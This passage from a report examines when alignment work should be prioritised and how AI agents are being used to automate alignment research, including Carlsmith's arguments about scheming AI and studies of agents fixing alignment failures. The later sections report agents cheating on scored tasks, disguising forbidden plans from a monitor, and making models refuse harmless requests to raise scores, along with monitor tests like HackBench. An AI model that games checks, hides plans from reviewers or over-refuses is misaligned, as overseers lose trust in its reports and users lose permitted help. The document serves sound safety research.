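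If the whole grant goes to one project, the quick one is worth 1 unit whatever happens, while the longer one has an expected value of 3 × (1 − *p*). These values are equal when *p* is two thirds. The team should choose the longer project if *p* is lower than that, and the quick one if it is higher.

The first million dollars spent on a project usually achieves more than the tenth, which is a reason to split money between quick and longer projects. If a project's value grows with the square root of its budget, the best ratio of spending on longer projects to spending on quick ones is (3 × (1 − *p*))², which gives the following results.

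| Chance of an early crisis | Expected value of the longer project (quick = 1) | Best single project | Best split: quick / longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | Longer | $1.0m / $9.0m |
| 20% | 2.4 | Longer | $1.5m / $8.5m |
| 50% | 1.5 | Longer | $3.1m / $6.9m |
| 67% | 1.0 | Either | $5.0m / $5.0m |
| 80% | 0.6 | Quick | $7.4m / $2.6m |
| 90% | 0.3 | Quick | $9.2m / $0.8m |

The turning point depends on how much better the longer project is. The team should switch to the quick project at 50% if the longer project's method is only twice as valuable as the test, but not until 90% if it is ten times as valuable. The table also assumes that the test keeps its full value until a later crisis. If new models had made it worthless by then, the turning point would rise from 67% to 75%.

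The team may also care more about an early crisis, because fewer people will have prepared for it. If work that helps in an early crisis counts double, the turning point falls to 50%. A possible crisis within the first year would not affect the choice between these two projects, since neither would be ready, but it would favour work that takes only a few months.

A team with permanent staff could also put everyone on the quick project for a year and then start the longer one, which would finish in year seven instead of year six. The delay would matter only if the crisis came in that seventh year, so the quick project would usually be worth doing first. This works less well if the theorists needed for the longer project couldn't help much with the quick one.

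### Does the date matter?

Wentworth, by contrast, argued in 2022 that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive hardly matter for choosing alignment research. He thought developers could implement, test and deploy the best existing idea in about eighteen months at most. If takeoff is further away than that, he thought researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether it comes in ten years or a hundred. He made an exception for training newcomers, where the relevant period is about five years.

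Wentworth's claim is convincing for distant dates, since a theorist has little reason to change direction when a forecast moves from 2060 to 2080. But he accepted that a substantial chance of a takeoff within eighteen months would matter, and the forecasts for 2027 fall within that period. By his rule, somebody should now be putting the best existing ideas into use.

Even if dangerous AI is more than eighteen months away, its expected arrival date can affect which research should come first. Daniel Paleka pointed out in reply that if dangerous AI comes within ten years, it is more likely to resemble current models. Methods for understanding today's models would then be more useful than if a different kind of AI came first. Wentworth agreed that the kind of AI matters a great deal but thought researchers should forecast that directly. A direct forecast would be better if they could make one,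 but the date is still useful evidence about the kind of AI to expect.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives different advice in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He argues that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that people should plan for a range of dates. His own median was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three years to a hundred. He put the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needed five years would lose only about a fifth of its expected value. He therefore thought AI safety professionals were probably neglecting slower work, such as foundational research and training students.

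Ord's method still works if the probabilities change, but his conclusion may not hold. If the chance of a crisis within five years is 80%, a five-year project has only a 20% chance of finishing in time, so it must be five times as valuable as a quick one to compete. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues suggest a higher chance of an early crisis, though they assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A slowdown would make longer projects more attractive again.

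In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader argued that most people should focus on early dates even without such high probabilities. He gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and he expected work aimed at an early crisis to help in a later one more often than work aimed at a later crisis would help in an early one. This seems right for many measurements and security improvements, which people can keep updating, but it is less clear for fixes tailored to one generation of models.

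Forethought recommends weighing each possible date for a crisis by its probability and by how much difference one's work would make if the crisis came then. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on an early AI takeover, because there would be too little time to train others. Funders have more reason to prepare for dates around 2035, because new organisations need years to put large sums to good use. The estimates behind this advice are rough, and Forethought's researchers say a slightly different model could have changed which dates ranked highest. The choice also depends on how much longer a project will take, so a theorist six months from finishing a five-year project may have good reason to complete it, while a student may not have good reason to start the same one.

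## Why use AI to do alignment research?

A project that would take people six years might take AI systems a few months, so some slow kinds of alignment research could be worth starting even when a crisis is expected soon. The argument for automating alignment research is that making a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) safe may take a great deal of work, and there could be little time to do it, because superintelligence could follow quickly once AI automates AI research. Human researchers are few and slow, but if one AI can do good alignment research, developers could run as many copies of it as their chips allow.

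About 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 by 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (April 2026). If the remaining work took 3,000 researcher-years, 600 people would need five years to finish it. If the takeoff period left them only one year, they would have to work five times faster. By the formula for partial automation given earlier, AI would then have to do at least 80% of the work, so tools that only write code would probably not be enough.

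Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, though it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress.

The amount of work is much less certain. If alignment needed only 300 researcher-years, the people already in the field could finish in six months. If it needed 30,000, they would take fifty years, and hiring would help only slowly.

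### The idea since 2022

In *Alignment MVP* (March 2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI aligned just enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest useful version of a product. Leike thought people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment. His team also had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automating research would let an organisation make progress on alignment by buying more compute.

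Leike also thought it was easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so people could pick the best of a million ideas from a future model. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a reader objected that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also favors strategies that only look promising. If 100 of the million ideas were good, and reviewers approved all of these but also 0.1% of the bad ones, they would approve about 1,100 ideas, of which only about 9% would be good.

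Leike argued that people who cannot recognise a good proposal, even with AI assistance, would also fail to adopt good proposals from humans. That is true, but a small field of human researchers produces far fewer proposals than AI could, so its reviewers have fewer chances to be fooled.

The idea became company policy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate AI, and finally train them to do alignment research. Its researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing this research instead of producing it. Some early evidence suggested that AI could help with reviewing, since people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments on them. But OpenAI acknowledged that even the least capable models that could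 help with alignment research might be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned.

A year later, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the plan its own team and the 20% pledge of compute. After the team collapsed, Leike continued the work at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes almost all his team's research code and that a human-level automated researcher is "in sight". In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. They valued the assistants highly, but far less than they would value a replacement for the staff. Anthropic has since tested the idea directly in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and again in August, when it described the results as "early positive signals".

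### How many researchers could AI supply?

Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) gives a sense of how much labour copying could provide. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. The paper estimates how many tokens the world could generate with the largest model it could train, assuming the training run uses a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of 2023, for a year.

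By the rules of thumb of the time, the best model for that much compute would have about 11 trillion parameters (learned numbers) and train on 20 times as many tokens, or 220 trillion. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the same chips could generate about 660 trillion tokens a year, or 21 million a second. Finnveden's figure is 23 million, and both round to 20 million.

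Anyone who can train such a model can therefore run a great many copies. Larger training runs would allow even more copies. By the same rules, a run with 1,000 times the compute uses about 32 times the data, so its chips could then generate about 32 times as many tokens per second.

To convert tokens into researchers, suppose that 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's work:

20,000,000 tokens per second ÷ 100 tokens per researcher-second = 200,000 researchers

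This is more than 300 times the number of people in the field in 2025. AI also works 24 hours a day, so matching it would take 600,000 people working eight hours a day.

A cautious company with a lead over its rivals could use this labour for alignment research. If it were one month ahead, it could stop improving its models for that month, put all its AI labour into alignment, and still be level with its rivals at the end. It would get 600,000 researcher-months, or 50,000 researcher-years, of work, which would take the 600 people 83 years. But the company would lose its whole lead if someone stole its model.

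The total is less impressive when the work has to be done in order. The calculation assumes that one copy of the model generates about 50 tokens a second. If the 100 tokens that equal one second of a researcher's work must be generated one after another, they take two seconds, so each AI researcher is half as fast as a person. If several copies can share the thinking, each AI researcher is faster, but there are fewer of them.

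| How the AI produces 100 tokens | Speed relative to a person | AI researchers at once | Sequential work done in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 100 | 0.5 times | 400,000 | 1.5 months |
| Two parallel chains of 50 | Equal | 200,000 | 3 months |
| Ten parallel chains of 10 | 5 times | 40,000 | 15 months |

The total is 600,000 researcher-months in every row. Another version of the calculation gives 15,000 researchers in the last row because it counts the longer working day in their speed but not in their number. One of the 25-year chains in Soares's toy model would still take 20 months at the highest speed and almost 17 years at the lowest. An experiment that has to run for a month would take up the whole lead in all three cases. A short lead therefore allows a huge number of small projects but very few long ones.

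Somebody also has to check the results. Even if checking takes only 1% as much work as the research, 6,000 people would have to spend the whole month on it, ten times as many as the field had in 2025.

Several of the 2023 assumptions are out of date. Companies now have far more compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports about 22 billion tokens a minute through the service that connects customers' software to its models. That is about 370 million a second, or 18 times the figure in the calculation. But it includes text that the models only read, which takes less compute to process, and the models are probably much smaller than the one Finnveden imagined.

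The exchange rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second was little more than a guess, and many models now write long reasoning before they answer. A later commenter said Finnveden's post had missed this. If a researcher-second takes 1,000 tokens, the estimate falls from 200,000 researchers to 20,000. Finnveden replied that long reasoning can still be a form of "lots of mediocre thinking", in which many weak steps add up to good work.

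AI may think faster than assumed. Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, argues that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to the speed of human thought, and points to specialised chips that already generate tokens very quickly. Faster chips would reduce the time needed for long chains of reasoning.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI can do everything a researcher does. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* speculatively estimated tens of millions of "digital workers", but only for tasks that AI could already do. If AI did 90% of alignment research and people did the rest at their old pace, the field would go at most ten times faster, however many copies of the AI ran. That would be a great help, but a month's lead would yield at most ten months of ordinary progress instead of 83 years.

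### The race between two feedback loops

The same AI researchers could work on capabilities instead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, examines this choice in *AI for AI safety* (March 2025). He compares the most capable AI that a developer has built, its "capability frontier", with the most capable AI it could build safely, its "safety range". If the frontier moves beyond the safety range, the developer may lose control of its AI.

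Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. The capability loop is the recursive self-improvement discussed earlier. In the safety loop, people use safe AI to learn how to handle more capable AI, then use that AI in the next round. If AI speeds up only the capability loop, the frontier will probably pass the safety range soon unless someone holds it back. The safety loop therefore has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

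Alignment research is only part of the safety loop. Carlsmith wants to use AI labour to strengthen three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. AI could do alignment research, but also repair weaknesses in the world's software so that a rogue AI has fewer computers to break into.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger. AI could design and run tests, or make forecasts that people can later compare with events.
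- Capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it. AI could help rivals negotiate an agreement, or develop chips that reveal how their owners use them.

AI would be most useful for alignment research during what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI can greatly improve the security factors but cannot take power from humanity, given the precautions in place. If people can delay development only for a limited time, he sees a case for doing so during this window. A six-month pause before it would allow six months of mostly human research, while the same pause during it would also allow six months of research done by AI. After the window, AI could overpower the people working with it, and they would be relying on it not to try.

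It's hard to know whether AI has reached this window. METR judged Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low risk but plausibly past an early-warning threshold, which would fit the beginning of the window. If we are at that point, a delay would be particularly valuable now. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) treats a similar question, how long a company should keep scaling its AI, as the most important part of its overall plan.

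Carlsmith acknowledges that saving all restraint for the window could go badly. Developers who race toward danger and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do so, and earlier slowdowns could make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice. The window might also be too short to use, or people might fail to get good research out of AI before it closes.

Some people think any AI that could do useful alignment research could also overpower people, so humans must make radical progress on alignment first. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, are even more pessimistic. He says they think people should not attempt the technical work at humanity's current level of intelligence, and should enhance human intelligence instead. That would probably require a long worldwide pause. A central question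 in the debate is therefore how dangerous the first useful AI researchers will be.

The window is also less clear than it seems, because an AI can be much better at some tasks than others. John Wentworth made this point in a comment on the essay, though he accepted a single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification for a toy model. An AI might be better than any person at breaking into computers but poor at judging alignment ideas. It could then become too dangerous to use before it became useful enough, even though its average ability seemed to put it inside the window.

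Wentworth had more serious doubts about the safety range. A company that did everything right might use an AI safely where a real company, which makes mistakes and coordinates poorly, could not. Different developers also have different safety ranges, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had noted many of these complications in an earlier essay but preferred a simpler model. This is a fair defence when the model is used to explain why safety must keep up. For deciding when to pause, it would be better to ask which specific tasks an AI can do and what harm it could cause.

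### How people would judge the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith borrows Leike's term "MVP" but requires the AI to safely do all alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, whereas Leike required only that it accelerate the research. Carlsmith argues that anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build this less capable AI, and would then have its help with the remaining work. People could continue to supervise the AI and check its work.

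Developers would have to be able to tell good research from bad even if the AI had no hostile aims. An AI may flatter its reviewers by confirming their opinions, cheat on the test that measures its success, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. Developers use their judgements of the research to train the AI, so mistaken judgements can teach it bad habits.

People can judge research by examining the work itself or by looking at how it was produced. With a physics textbook, they can check the arguments, or ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. They judge their human colleagues' work in both ways, and they usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They know much less about what an AI is trying to do, so they have to examine its work more carefully.

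AI can help people examine alignment research. It can split a long argument into parts that are easier to check, or two AIs can debate a claim while a person judges. Carlsmith doubts that these methods always work, since even a large team of untrained people would probably struggle to judge new research in string theory. But alignment researchers would only need to judge work at about their own level, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

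Researchers could also study how the AI behaves on problems they can check. For example, they might train it on easy physics problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones. If it does, that would be some evidence that it will remain reliable on problems too hard for them to check, provided it is not deliberately misleading them.

How difficult the judging is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

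| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising or lowering a number | They look at the score | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science and mathematics | They use experiments, predictions and proofs | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned in other ways |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether an overall safety plan is sound |

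He would start with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, because people have a much better record of settling disputes in science than in philosophy or politics. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists. They can inspect and change every part of a model and repeat an experiment quickly, often with little compute.

Proofs are useful in a narrower way. A computer can verify every step of a proof, but people must still decide whether the theorem describes the real system. A proof that an idealised agent never deceives its user provides little evidence about models that do not resemble that agent.

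Carlsmith thinks automated experimental research could then make conceptual research easier to judge. AI researchers could, for instance, insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and test which forms of debate help people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to rediscover them. The methods that worked best would help people judge arguments about alignment questions that nobody has answered yet.

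AI could run these experiments before anyone trusted it with conceptual questions, so the plan is not circular. Its weak point is the move from questions with known answers to questions without them. People may learn to catch planted errors but still miss the ones an AI makes by itself, so automated research could mislead them even if the AI has no intent to deceive.

Leike reported in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. He is less worried about this than Carlsmith, because researchers currently spend only a small part of their time on judgements of taste, and AI could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Automating the engineering would free a lot of time, but deciding whether a new model is safe may take only an afternoon and still matter more than months of engineering.

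### Scheming and scarce resources

All of this becomes harder if the AI is scheming. It might sabotage alignment research while doing capability research honestly, hold back good ideas, or try to escape. Reviewers who are good at finding honest mistakes may miss errors the AI has hidden on purpose.

Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first AI systems capable of the work may not scheme, which he considered plausible if they resemble the models of early 2025. If they do scheme, developers may be able to detect and correct it. As a last resort, developers could use a scheming AI under tight control and accept only research they can check thoroughly. He finds this frightening and thinks developers should look for another plan first. If they do it anyway, experimental work would be safer than conceptual work, because they could rely on the results without trusting the AI.

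Developers have no agreed way to tell which of these situations they are in. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough.

A trustworthy AI researcher would still need resources. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and adapting AI to alignment tasks takes a lot of ordinary engineering. The AI would also need compute that the company could use to improve its products. If 20 million tokens a second were a company's entire capacity and alignment received 6% of it, the 200,000 researchers would become 12,000. The company would then need time to use their results, so Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if automation succeeds.

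He doesn't think people should count on the alternatives. Alignment may be easy, or dangerous AI may be far away, but nobody can make either true. A long global pause would give people time to do the work themselves, but he doubts that governents would sustain one. AI could also help develop whole brain emulation, in which detailed copies of human brains run on computers and could do the research at high speed, but that would probably require a considerable pause too. Even if automated research didn't solve alignment, it could still help, because experiments that revealed the danger clearly might persuade governments and companies to stop.

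## What have AI systems achieved as alignment researchers?

AI agents have outperformed human researchers on several alignment problems, but only where a computer can score each attempt. The main evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, people chose the problem and built the scoring system, while agents came up with the ideas and ran the experiments.

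### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a simpler version of this problem, in which a weak AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. Ideally, the stronger model learns the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. (Jan Leike is one of the colleagues.) In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train the student well anyway. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

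performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the student gets when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher judges 60% of the pairs correctly and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. The copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in roughly 110 hours over the seven days, so the agents did better partly because they tried more things.

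The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. They did better when each one had a different, vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. A fixed workflow made them worse, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

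Some of the methods that worked came from research directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method kept the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model internally groups similar texts. It trained the student only on those examples and recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success, because they could submit predictions any number of times and keep the best-scoring version. Tests on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

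The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, less than the best method did, so the best method has apparently not been tried at that scale. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

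The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

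### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered more kinds of misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten common failures and assigned agents one failure at a time to fix. Four concern honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). In two others, outsiders manipulate the model by disguising a harmful request (a "jailbreak") or by hiding instructions in a text that the model reads ("prompt injection"). The rest are power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and violations of privacy. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that clearly had the problem.

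A run went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature and wrote a short recipe for each relevant method.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and explained it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code. It rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
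4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard, and the agent began again. This continued for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. They combined these shares over three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results and gives a score of zero if a method fails to improve on even one benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, while an ordinary average would give it 63%.

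Agents found useful methods for all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that the best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The researchers then tested the leading methods on another benchmark for each failure, which the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Giving the agents several benchmarks to improve at once mattered a great deal. In a separate test, one team had only one benchmark, for prompt injection, and closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

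Another check used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another and grades the result. The agents' methods made models safer in almost all of these audits, but sometimes by much less than the benchmarks suggested. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the benchmark gap. In the audit, which scores models from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), it lowered the model's score from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the best score. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well. The audit result for prompt injection was more encouraging, as the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

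The fixes also weakened some of the models' other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each instruction-following score came from only 200 test prompts, so it was uncertain by about six points in either direction, and a method failed the check only if it lost more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered this score for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop is conclusive, but if they were all due to chance, about half the scores should have risen. The mathematics score fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run, though general knowledge mostly held up.

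Chen and colleagues originally wrote that the winning methods preserved general capability. They now say that their check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. They also narrowed the title to "well-characterized" alignment failures, which is fair because the agents need a benchmark for a failure before they can start to fix it.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

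To compare these results with human work, the researchers paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The study's staff then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

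The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human researchers. This comparison overstates the difference because it sets the agents' best method against the average human idea. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human idea must have closed between 62% and 71% of the gap.

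Even this comparison isn't fair to the people. They had to describe a complete method without seeing any results, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure and could correct their mistakes. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of six only 1.3. Picking the highest of many slightly random scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues accept these points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

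The two best ideas for reducing deception, one from a person and one from the agent, were both to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. The people could not iterate on their ideas, and a person who had seen a first version fail might well have thought of adding such pairs too.

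A fairer test would give people the same chips and the same number of attempts, but it would be expensive. The study paid people $150 an hour, so an idea that took someone the full eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips they used for training. Whether agents have better ideas than people may not matter much to a developer deciding how to spend a budget if the agents can try 150 ideas for less than the price of one human proposal.

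The researchers also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 runs from a human proposal and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may have added little because the agents mostly used methods that were already in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. AI judges rated the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking about as original as the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only unusual proposals, the winning method did much better in the power-seeking audit but worse in the sycophancy audit.

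### Aligning larger and newer models

The August study also included an early attempt to have one generation of AI align the next. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8.

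Anthropic calculates that this was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure. The comparison favors the agent because it could repeatedly check its progress on the audit that decided the final score, while Anthropic's usual training also has to prepare a model for situations the audit doesn't cover. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the two models had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158). The result is still impressive, but it provides little evidence about whether a weak model could align a much stronger one.

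The researchers also had agents try to fix ten safety problems at once in two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, twelve agents worked for a week with eight chips apiece. Both models improved on all ten problems, and fixing one rarely made another much worse. But the agents often raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method got 48.0 out of 100 but failed the checks for this reason, and the best method that passed them all scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed because they made the model refuse too much.

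Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities have turned this kind of work into a repeating cycle. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a model with several kinds of jailbreak and collect the attacks that succeed. An AI agent then runs small trials of different ways to train the model against these attacks and develops the most promising ones at full scale. The best new version replaces the old one if it is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The cycle then repeats with the new version until no candidate passes.

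They tried this on four open models, which improved for one to three rounds. The hardest test was a multi-turn attack that hadn't been used in training. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. It succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the four leading commercial and open models they tested for comparison. After the four open models were instead trained with A3, apparently the automated agent for safety training that Anthropic presented in March 2026, the attack succeeded between 57% and 96% of the time.

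Three of the models kept most of their general ability, but the fourth, Ministral, lost five points on a test of scientific reasoning and three on general knowledge, neither of which the system's check measured. Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive in a limited sense, since the model under repair changes from round to round while the search procedure stays the same. The agent chose from a few attacks and training methods that people had supplied. It was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so much of the success probably comes from the procedure people built around it. The work also concerns resistance to harmful requests, which is only a small part of giving a model the right aims.

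### Catching agents that cheat

In the August study, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training examples that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (a few attempts involved more than one of these). One repeated run reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

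This count depends on how much the monitor missed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested how well AI models find such tricks. Their paper, *Aligning Autoresearch*, introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 records of AI agents doing research, each containing some cheating. A typical record is more than a million characters long and contains 264 commands, of which usually only one is part of a trick. A monitor has to name the exact commands.

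The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of its flags were correct. Its combined score for the two was 65 out of 100. The next-best model scored 61, and the other six scored 53 or less. Claude Opus 4.8, which served as the monitor in the August study, found only 55%. If it missed the same share of the cheating in August, the true rate would be between 4% and 5%.

That estimate is very rough. In August the monitor only had to recognise that an attempt involved cheating, which is easier than naming the command. Another AI model had planted the tricks in 128 of the HackBench records, because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

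### Work without a score

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could build the benchmarks that agents compete on. They asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create tests for AI research agents and make them harder over ten rounds without making them unfair. AI judges rejected faulty versions, such as one that accidentally included the answers.

The agent could do every step of building a benchmark on its own, but the benchmark was too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The researchers then told the agent, in one sentence, to test whether a scientist's reply really answers a reviewer's criticism, and Opus 5 scored 83. When a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material, the benchmark was harder still, and Opus 5 scored 66. A second benchmark, on avoiding research ideas that have already failed, showed a smaller increase in difficulty, with the score falling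 from 91 to 84.

People could also help when the agent got stuck. After five rounds on a third benchmark, about finding hidden errors in training code, Muse Spark could still solve more than 92% of its own test. The researchers then split the run into two versions and gave three pieces of advice in one of them, such as setting a job that takes several hours. Muse Spark's score fell to 64% with the advice, but only to 88% without it.

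The evidence is limited, since each benchmark had only ten tasks and the researchers ran the agent without help just once. Muse Spark also built the tests, took them and judged their quality. Still, human direction helped agents build tests, whereas in the August study human ideas didn't help them find training methods. An agent can see straight away from a leaderboard whether its new method is better than the last one, but it's much harder to tell whether a test measures something worth knowing.

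Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tried to automate its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which appeared a month later, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

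In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These weren't alignment tasks, but the same habits would be a serious problem in alignment research. In the August study, the leaderboard compensated for these habits, because an agent could see that its first attempt was mediocre and had to keep trying. An agent that must judge its own work could easily stop too early or reject someone else's better idea.

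### Which steps AI has automated

The experiments suggest that AI can now do most of the middle of an alignment project, but much less of the beginning and end.

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Very little | Decide which failures matter |
| Decide how to measure success | Builds working tests, but often easy ones | Choose the benchmarks and check that they are valid |
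| Review the literature and propose methods | Nearly all of it, mostly with variations on known methods | Set the rules |
| Write code, train models and compare results | Nearly all of it | Build the system in which agents work |
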